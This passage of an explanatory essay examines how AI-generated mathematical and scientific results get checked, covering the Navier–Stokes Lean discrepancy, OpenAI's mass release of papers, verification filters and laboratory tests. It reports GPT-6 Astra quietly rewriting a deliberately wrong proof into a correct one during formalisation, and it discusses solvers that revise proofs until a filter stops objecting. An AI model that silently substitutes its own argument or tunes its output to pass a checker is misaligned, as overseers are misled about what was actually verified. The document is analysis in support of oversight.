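$$C_T\Bigl[(B_R^{1/2}+1)\Bigl(\frac{A_R}{R}+\frac{1}{R^2}\Bigr)+R^{-7/4}B_R^{3/4}\Bigr].$$

$B_R$ measures how large $w$ is within the cutoff, and $A_R$ measures how steeply $w$ changes there. The last terms of the two limits agree, but only the Lean limit depends on $A_R$. The paper bounds $B_R$ in terms of $A_R$, but removing $A_R$ would require a bound in the other direction. This makes it hard to tell which limit is stronger.

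The two proofs also justify their limits differently. The written proof cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express pressure in terms of velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about these operators, so it also needs an inequality about the derivatives of $w$, which introduces $A_R$. It establishes its limit at every moment in time, while the paper does so at almost every moment.

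Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. In the paper by Bastounis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch after a little over three minutes. But the prompts included which lemma or bound to examine and the team's suspicion of a mistranslation, so this is weak evidence that a model would find such mismatches without such hints.

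*Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error* (Reed, 2026) calls the discrepancy an error in the proof, which is misleading because nobody has shown that either version of Lemma 8.6 is false. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but doesn't guarantee the written proof, which they think should go through ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told Reed that they don't say it is correct either.

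OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution and that the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one of the proofs and that the 166 pages people are trying to read contain the other.

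How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. A mathematician who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen can rely on the Lean code if the final statement is right. But one who wants to use the four-derivative bound from Lemma 8.6 in her own work would have to verify the written argument herself, because Lean has not checked that bound.

### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

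Bastounis and colleagues use the cubic from the start of this section to show how a translation can hide a mistake. They wrote a deliberately bad proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0$ when $x\ge-1$. It claims that the cubic equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and that neither factor is negative for such $x$. Both claims are false. At $x=0$ the cubic equals 1 but the product equals $-1$, and $x-1$ is negative when $x<1$.

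They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof, with the factorisation corrected to $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which has its double root at 1. A faithful translation would have kept the wrong factorisation, and Lean would have rejected it because `ring` can't prove a false identity. A user who heard only that the Lean version compiled might easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

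A model can also replace a correct written argument with a different one. In another example, the written proof first rewrites a symmetric matrix in a more convenient form and then shows that a certain sum can't be negative. The model skipped the rewriting and used the symmetry directly, which also works.

This is expected, given how autoformalisation usually works. The AI system drafts a Lean proof based on the written one and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the Lean proof still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof contains a real mistake, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

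### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no translation program can remove the problem in every case. Their theorem is about definitions that may not define anything.

Suppose a textbook has an endless list of polynomials $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)$ with whole-number coefficients. The writer picks one and defines $n^*$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers. He then sets $r=1/(n^*+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$. This identity holds for every number, but if the equation has a solution for every $n$, then neither $n^*$ nor $r$ exists. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in that case, so it must determine whether $n^*$ exists.

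Lean won't necessarily catch the mistake. Suppose the polynomial is $x_1+x_2-n$. For every $n$, the equation has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$, so there is no $n^*$. Bastounis and colleagues give a short Lean version that still compiles. It uses a Lean function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets $n^*=0$ and $r=1$, and the algebra is valid for those values.

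Finding out whether $n^*$ exists is harder than deciding whether a program halts. For a single value of $n$, whether the equation has a solution is a halting question, since a program could try all the possible values of the unknowns and stop if it found a solution. With a machine that answered every halting question correctly, the translator could check $n=0$, then $n=1$, and so on. This search would find $n^*$ if it exists, but would otherwise go on forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no method can determine whether $n^*$ exists for every polynomial on the list, even with such a machine.

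They get still harder problems from definitions with more layers of "there is" and "for every", so they claim informally that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Stated precisely, "any" covers only problems at a finite level of a particular hierarchy of difficulty. The claim also applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists.

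A practical translator could return "unknown" for cases it can't settle. The overseer can then send the text back, as she could with the program whose halting depended on Goldbach's conjecture. She can also ask for a separate Lean proof that the set in the definition isn't empty. Nobody could supply one for $x_1+x_2-n$, so the request would expose the mistake. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator must leave some cases undecided, and they consider designing a trustworthy one a major open problem.

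More importantly, the theorem is about the worst case over an infinite list of definitions, and an overseer usually has one statement to check. For Navier–Stokes, she needs experts to confirm that the Lean code has the correct equations, notion of smoothness and conditions on the force. They have to be careful, because a missing condition could make the statement trivial. But the statement does not get longer when the proof does, so the experts' task would be much the same if the proof were 17 million lines long.

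Translating whole books means giving thousands of statements this attention. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who looked at one book for which the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find one without a fatal error. These were comments in an online discussion, not a systematic count. But the project had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning, and those checks evidently missed a good deal.

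### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe the problem in a way that also applies outside mathematics. Every check involves a claim, an *artefact* (what someone runs through the checker), and a *verdict* (what the checker reports). For OpenAI's proof, the claims are in the paper, the artefact is the Lean code, and the verdict is that the code compiles.

If Lean accepts the code without `sorry` or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms. Lean does not check whether the artefact matches the original claim. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim with the same objects, conditions and conclusion, including every number, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. Hansen considers the Navier–Stokes code faithful to the main statement, but not to the argument or to every intermediate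 lemma.

They propose a *fidelity audit* to examine what Lean leaves unchecked. Before the audit starts, someone writes down the claim in the author's own words, every reading it allows, and whether the argument matters as well as the statement. This target is then fixed. The auditor may be an AI system, but without human approval it may not, for example, swap in an easier statement, add undisclosed conditions, or quietly repair the author's argument, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic.

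The audit has nine steps:

1. Take the fixed target.
2. Extract the claims again from the original text.
3. Work out which artefact checks which claim, and how.
4. Look for mechanical problems, such as `sorry`, extra axioms and default values for things that don't exist.
5. Translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language.
6. Change one condition or number at a time and run the check again.
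7. Compare the list from step 3 with the one that the original builders made.
8. Record every mismatch and how serious it is.
9. Propose a verdict on each claim.

To try step 6 on the cubic, we can replace the condition $x\ge-1$ with $x\ge-2$. This makes the theorem false, since the cubic equals $-9$ at $x=-2$, so the Lean proof should fail. If it still passed, the proof would not depend on the condition, and the artefact would probably prove something other than the claim.

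The table gives the five possible verdicts, each with a case that seems to fit it.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The cubic theorem, if only its truth matters |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The cubic theorem, if the author's argument matters too |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Lemma 8.6, with five extra derivatives instead of four |
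| Undecided | Nobody can yet say whether the artefact is faithful | A claim with two possible readings |
| Not proven | An honest attempt failed | The cubic proof with the wrong factorisation left in |

A human has to decide what to do about each open mismatch and choose between readings of an ambiguous claim. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a claim that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$ for $x\ge0$ is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679. Their software tested both readings, and Lean disproved that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the claim's author knows which reading she meant.

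Agreement between several AI systems doesn't remove the need for this decision, because they may all misread the claim in the same way. The software that Eigner and colleagues built has the same weakness, because one AI system writes the code for every tool and the translations back into ordinary language. They ran it on only two short claims and did not carry out the audit on either, so nobody knows how many mismatches the audit would catch or how much human time it would take. The Navier–Stokes proof would not be a fair test of the audit, because Eigner and colleagues took its list of failure patterns from the paper by Bastounis and colleagues. Finding the same mismatches again would be little evidence that the audit can find new ones.

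## What happens when results outnumber the people who can check them?

Hansen's team took two weeks to notice that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean code. The team published its findings on 6 October 2026, and OpenAI released another 722 papers the same day.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It put the manuscripts in a public repository, sorted into 372 families of related results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost every result came from one AI agent given a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT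 Pro. Many of the papers run to over 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so reading one can take far longer.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. A counterexample can sometimes serve as its own certificate, as the 593 spheres did, but most of the release consists of general proofs that somebody has to follow or formalise.

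According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in the repository that the results were at different stages of verification and that roughly 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, also about 42%, while Hindustan Times counts only 127 solved problems with Lean code. These sources are probably counting different things, since a family can contain several manuscripts. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no formal check.

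The formalised results still need some human checking. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists 19 as having a formalised main result. Those labels come from a first reading of the repository, without compiling the code or tracing all the proofs' dependencies.

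On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's account in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify hypotheses and dependencies, and fix an outdated citation. Reports differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the sign error, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

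Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is about 2%, but this is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because few can have been read carefully within a day. Leech and colleagues also point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that for a human the work would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era and was more important than the Navier–Stokes proof. Hector Pasten, who had looked at some of the papers, noticed that they cited other people's work better than before.

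Others doubted that they could use the papers at all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article also quotes GPT-5.6 Sol's response to a question about the release, which called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, since a model can be wrong about a proof it can't follow.

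Even finding the papers worth checking takes work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean verification, which would have given mathematicians much less work at the start.

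On 29 November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and that three had been withdrawn. There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts experts have read and accepted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean code.

Later work has supported at least one of the claims. International Business Times describes a result that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows immediately from the full Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in Lean in November. The statement is therefore almost certainly true, but OpenAI's own proof of it could still be wrong.

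On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results to check, according to Hindustan Times. It published two of them but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This spares mathematicians from reading a possibly wrong proof, but prevents them from helping to find any mistakes.

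### The missing failures

Sutherland also argued that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. Hindustan Times reports that the company has released no data on which problems those were. OpenAI had made a similar omission in August, when it announced solutions to ten problems and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

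For the October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues divide 372 by 4,000 to get a success rate of about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Someone who saw only the 372 families could easily think the model solves most of what it attempts. But readers can't tell from the total which kinds of problem the model fails to solve, or what it does when it fails.

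To judge the successes, an overseer needs to know how often the model wrote a wrong proof instead of reporting failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote plausible but wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI's internal review accepted 1% of them. Then 36 of the 372 published families would be wrong, or about one in ten. If the model had instead reported failure on nearly all of the 3,600, the review would have had very few wrong proofs to accept. Outsiders can't tell from the published papers alone which case is closer to the truth.

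Publishing the failed attempts would also let others measure how often their checkers accept wrong proofs. This requires realistic wrong proofs, and OpenAI may have many.

### Why a fixed error rate gets worse

The example shows that a checker's false-positive rate does not determine what proportion of the accepted results are false. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies how this proportion changes as a system makes more discoveries. In the paper's model, an AI system repeatedly generates candidate results, a checker accepts some of them, and the system's developers retrain it on the results accepted so far.

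Let $M$ be the share of outputs that are true and new, and $U$ the share that are false. The rest are true results that the system has already found. The checker accepts a new true result with probability $r$ and a false one with probability $\delta$, which is its false-positive rate. New true results then enter the collection at a rate of $rM$ per output, and false ones at a rate of $\delta U$. The share of new acceptances that are false is

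$$f=\frac{\delta U}{rM+\delta U}.$$

Suppose a checker has $r=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, and half of a system's outputs are false, so $U=0.5$. Early on, 10% of the system's outputs might be new and true. Out of 10,000 outputs, the checker would then accept 900 of the 1,000 that are new and true, and 50 of the 5,000 that are false. About 5% of these 950 acceptances are false.

Later, when the system has found most of the easy results, perhaps only 0.2% of its outputs are new and true. Then 10,000 outputs contain 20 new true results, of which the checker accepts 18. It still accepts 50 false ones, so about 74% of the new acceptances are false. The checker is as good as before, and a test of its error rate would produce the same result.

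The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate that would keep false results at 5% of new acceptances.

| $M$ | New true results accepted per 10,000 outputs | False results accepted | Share false | $\delta$ needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 900 | 50 | 5% | 0.95% |
| 0.02 | 180 | 50 | 22% | 0.19% |
| 0.002 | 18 | 50 | 74% | 0.019% |

When $M$ falls by a factor of fifty, the tolerable error rate falls by the same factor. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the *contamination trap*. An overseer who approved a checker based on its early record would have to keep improving it or accept a growing share of false results.

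They also estimate how quickly new discoveries become rare. Suppose the chance of producing the $j$-th most accessible result falls in proportion to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$. If the total share of true outputs, including repeats, doesn't shrink towards zero, finding $D$ different results takes a number of outputs proportional to $D^\alpha$. If $\alpha=2$, finding twice as many results takes four times as many outputs. Each doubling of $D$ then halves $M$, so if $U$ stays the same, the overseer can tolerate only half the previous false-positive rate.

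The simple formula assumes that the outputs in each round are independent, and that the checker's decisions about them are too. Independence can fail, as it did when OpenAI's sign error brought down three manuscripts. The formula also assumes that new true results rarely turn up twice in the same round, and that the checker is equally likely to accept any of them. If less familiar results are harder to recognise as correct, $r$ will fall as well, making the problem worse.

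Other departures from the assumptions make the problem less severe. The formula counts a false result every time the checker accepts it but counts a true result only once, so it overstates the number of different false results if the system keeps repeating the same ones. I also hold $U$ constant, but a system that makes fewer mistakes as it improves gives the checker fewer false results to accept.

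A mistake can also spread through retraining. If a system keeps a false result and its developers reward the system for producing similar ones, later versions will produce more of them. Avestimehr and colleagues show that tying each new version to a fixed starting distribution limits this drift, but it does not remove the false results the system has already kept.

Proof assistants largely avoid the trap because their false-positive rate $\delta$ is close to zero for the formal statement. The trap is a greater danger for the results in OpenAI's release that have no Lean code. For those, $\delta$ depends on human readers and AI reviewers, and nobody knows its value.

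### Searching for errors before an expert reads the proof

One response is to use AI systems to discard bad proofs, so that experts spend less time on them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built an AI filter called OSVerify that either rejects a proof or passes it to a human expert, who makes the final decision.

Correct proofs of hard open problems are rare and difficult to replace. Nie and colleagues therefore first limit the share of valid proofs that the filter may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, they try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible. They call this *one-sided verification*.

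The filter works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again.
2. It searches the whole proof and each part for possible errors, and explains how each one might invalidate the proof. It can see the full proof throughout.
3. A second stage, the *validator*, considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main experiments it does this 16 times for each error.
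4. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives. The filter rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

The design applies the generation-verification gap to checking itself, since judging one objection should be easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs with the same model in both roles. They measured how well the model's scores separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. It got 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

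They compared OSVerify with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the filter counts the votes to reject. They chose fairly weak models to simulate problems beyond a model's own ability, and gave them neither Lean nor the reference solutions. The table shows the false-positive rates for gpt-oss-120b when the filter may reject at most 5% of valid proofs.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
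|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition problems) | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (AI solutions that experts marked step by step) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the validator. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the valid proofs in the same test set, while a real user would have to choose it beforehand.

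OSVerify has also found mistakes that other reviewers missed. Nie and colleagues ran it with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more serious case. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer, and OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

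### When the search finds nothing

If the first stage proposes no errors, the proof gets a score of zero and passes without going to the validator. A correct proof therefore gets the same verdict as one whose mistake the model can't recognise, and improving the validator doesn't change that.

This limit shows up in the results for Hard2Verify. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator was already catching about as many bad proofs as the error search allowed, so training it left little to gain. About 15% of the invalid proofs still passed. Splitting the proof into smaller parts to search helps, but most of the improvement comes from the first two rounds of splitting.

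A pass is also weak evidence when valid proofs are rare. Let $p$ be the share of candidate proofs that are valid and $\varphi$ the share of valid proofs that the filter rejects. For every valid proof that reaches an expert, the number of invalid ones that also do is on average

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{p\,(1-\varphi)}.$$

Suppose that 5% of candidates are valid and the filter performs as the untrained version did on FirstProof-Eval, with $\delta=0.42$ and $\varphi=0.05$. The expert then receives about 8.4 invalid proofs for every valid one, compared with 12.8 under voting. This saves her a good deal of work, but almost nine in ten of the proofs that pass are still wrong. If only 1% of candidates are valid, she receives about 44 invalid proofs per valid one. The contamination trap then returns, because she either has more proofs to check or accepts more false results if she starts treating a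 pass as acceptance.

The errors that get through may also become harder to find. Nie and colleagues connected OSVerify to a system that solves mathematical problems, so that the solver could revise its proofs when the filter flagged problems. The combined system produced proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with other fields, and human experts later confirmed them. But a solver that keeps revising until the filter flags nothing may remove its mistakes or only turn them into ones the filter can't detect. The proof passes the filter in both cases, so the experts had to check that these proofs were correct.

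## What does a laboratory test establish about an AI-designed molecule or material?

A chemist who receives the design of a new molecule has nothing to test until someone makes it, whereas a mathematician can start checking a proof as soon as she has the text. The chemist then has to find out what was made and what it does, which can be harder than making it.

### Proteins designed to stick

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body and blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it. A *binder* is a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company's AI model, Claude, designed small binders from scratch. The work had four stages:

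1. Claude chose where on the target the binder should attach.
2. It ran publicly available specialist models, which proposed shapes and amino-acid sequences and predicted how each protein would fold against the target.
3. It revised the designs over several rounds and picked 30 for each target.
4. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

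Anthropic's staff gave opening instructions of roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments) but no scientific guidance after that. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, with at least one binding design for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate depended on the model and on whether it worked on all the targets at once.

| Model | How it worked | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
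| Claude Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One target at a time, in 24-hour sessions | 35.1% |

Binding can be tight or loose. Chemists describe its strength with the dissociation constant $K_D$. In the simplest case, if free binder is present at concentration $c$, the share of target molecules that it occupies is

$$\frac{c}{c+K_D}.$$

For at least six targets, Claude designed a binder with a $K_D$ below 10 nanomolar. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, such a binder occupies more than half of the target molecules. A binder with a $K_D$ of 1,000 nanomolar would occupy only about 1% at the same concentration, so a drug based on it would need a much higher dose.

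The outside firms did the measurements, but the success rates are Anthropic's own figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed them. Anthropic also says that 10 to 15% is typical for such campaigns, based on its own calculation from Proteinbase, a public collection of designs. This comparison is loose because some targets are far harder than others. Claude's success rate ranged from 0% on one target to 90% on another, so a different mix of targets could have produced a very different average.

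Results on the same target are easier to compare. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 40% of its designs for RBX1, a protein, bound to the target, compared with 3.7% in a competition that Adaptyv had run. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner. However, Anthropic allowed up to 2,500 hours on high-end chips for each target, and the entrants may have had much less computing power.

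This check works well because Anthropic named the property beforehand and the firms could measure it directly. The firms didn't need to know the reasoning behind Claude's prediction that a design would bind, or whether it was sound. A design could also clearly fail. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip, produced confirmed binding.

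Those failures are evidence of how often the test gives false positives. If it mistook 5% of non-binders for binders, independently each time, the chance of seeing no false positives among 90 non-binders would be $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%. So the false-positive rate for this target was probably below 5%, though it could be higher for a stickier target.

A binding measurement provides much less evidence about whether a protein would make a good medicine. The protein might attach to its target without changing what the target does, or it might break down in the blood or provoke an immune reaction. For example, Opus 4.8 designed proteins that bind the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, an inflammation signal that the drug Humira blocks. Binding all three versions makes animal studies easier, but researchers still have to run those studies to find out whether the proteins reduce inflammation.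 Anthropic itself calls a tight binder just the first step towards a drug.

### A robot laboratory's new materials

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with researchers from Google DeepMind, described an automated laboratory called A-Lab. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. An algorithm then classified each attempt as a success or failure, and changed the recipe after a failure. Chemistry World reports that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and that the team claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

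The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes computer-predicted compounds nobody has made. The team counted a compound as new if it was missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has about 200,000 entries for known crystals.

A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They accepted that the robots had made something and called many aspects of the work impressive, but they disagreed about what the powders were.

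A-Lab identified its powders by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. If the layers repeat at distance $d$ and the X-rays have wavelength $\lambda$, there can be a peak at the angle $\theta$ for which

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta.$$

A powder contains tiny crystals that point in every direction, so a diffraction measurement gives a row of peaks at different angles. To interpret it, chemists usually propose a structure, calculate the peaks it should produce, and adjust its details until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce the same peaks.

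### Order, disorder and a missing peak

Many of the disputed compounds differ from known ones only in how their atoms are arranged. Each kind of atom has its own positions in an *ordered* crystal, while two kinds of atom share the same positions at random in a *disordered* one.

Chemists can use X-rays to distinguish ordered from disordered crystals of Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted ordered crystal, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with all-magnesium layers. This pattern repeats about every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the commonly used X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, $\sin\theta$ is about 0.183, so $\theta$ is about 10.6 degrees. Chemists usually plot $2\theta$, so they would look for a peak near 21.1 degrees.

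If the magnesium and nickel atoms are mixed at random, every layer has the same composition on average, so the arrangement repeats every 2.1 ångströms and the peak disappears. Leeman and colleagues did not find this peak in A-Lab's measurement.

They could also work out what the powder probably was. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the side of the crystal's repeating cube changes roughly in a straight line from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's structure file gave 4.203. The share of nickel oxide is therefore about

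$$\frac{4.214-4.203}{4.214-4.172}\approx 0.26,$$

very close to the quarter that the recipe called for. The robots had evidently combined the right ingredients in the right proportions. But the result was almost certainly a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for years, not the ordered compound that the Materials Project predicted.

X-rays could hardly settle the question for some other samples. One predicted compound contains tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a neutral tin atom has 50 while a neutral antimony atom has 51, so swapping them changes the pattern very little. Leeman and colleagues showed that a known disordered compound, together with some tin oxide, explained A-Lab's data well. They preferred this simpler explanation, although it doesn't rule out the predicted, ordered compound.

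The table shows the problems Leeman and colleagues found in 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, meaning the target supposedly made up at least half the powder. One sample can have several problems, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
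| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but others had already reported the compound | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have found a new material should also test whether known materials could explain the data. Popper similarly demanded that a test be a real attempt to refute the claim. A-Lab's procedure mainly checked whether the data matched its target, so it could easily misidentify a known compound as a new one.

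The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that they meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 samples as in the table. The team also removed one compound that it had mistakenly included in the training data.

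The correction withdraws the claim that the materials were new to science but keeps the claim that the platform identified most of them correctly. Part of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as making the target. Mg₃NiO₄ was a success only if a disordered mixture with the right composition is enough, without the predicted ordering. Leeman and colleagues don't claim to have settled every case. They had to recover the measurements from published graphs, and they say that others may be able to improve on their fits.

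On either account, making the samples was the easier part. The robots took 17 days to make them, but chemists were still arguing about the products more than three months after the paper came out.

### The assumptions behind a test

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the sample and the surrounding theory. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the assumptions and $O$ is the predicted observation, the test has the form

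$$(H\land A_1\land\dots\land A_n)\Rightarrow O.$$

If a predicted observation doesn't occur, at least one of the premises behind the prediction is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. That is why Lakatos thought Newton's theory would have survived if Galle had not found Neptune. A successful prediction is also inconclusive, because a different hypothesis might predict the same observation.

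This *Duhem problem* came up in the binder experiment. One of Anthropic's 16 original targets, the mature form of a protein called GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately in the tests. An apparent success might have been due to this stickiness, and an apparent failure might have meant that the clumps were hiding the binding site. Anthropic called the data inconclusive and excluded the target. Researchers could use such exclusions to hide failures, but Anthropic disclosed this one, and counting the target as a failure would only change the result from 14 of 15 to 14 of 16.

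For A-Lab, the same kind of decision mattered much more. When a predicted structure fitted badly, the team sometimes suspected disorder and tried a disordered version instead. Duhem's argument allows this, since the assumption of perfect ordering could well have been wrong. But the ordering was often the only difference between the predicted compound and a known one, so by dropping it the team also lost its reason for calling the material new.

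Duhem's argument doesn't mean that every explanation of a failed test is equally good. Researchers can often test the assumptions separately. For example, they can check whether a protein is sticky in general by testing whether it also binds to an unrelated protein.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude raw instrument files to analyse, one of which was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how to read it. A mistake in that reading could have produced a convincing but false measurement of a compound's purity, so before analysing the data, Claude used its reading to recalculate the totals that the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans, and they matched. This makes a serious misreading of the file unlikely, but it doesn't show that the instrument was working properly.

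A Lean check also relies on assumptions, such as the kernel having no serious bugs. But these are the same for every proof, so people can test them thoroughly once and rely on them many times. A laboratory, by contrast, has to consider the condition of every new sample.

### Waiting for the laboratory

Claude's design sessions lasted one or two days, but testing binders in a laboratory still takes weeks. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Once the Lean code exists, anyone can copy it and run the check again with little effort. Repeating a laboratory test requires equipment, staff and more of the sample, and for some substances the test would be dangerous.

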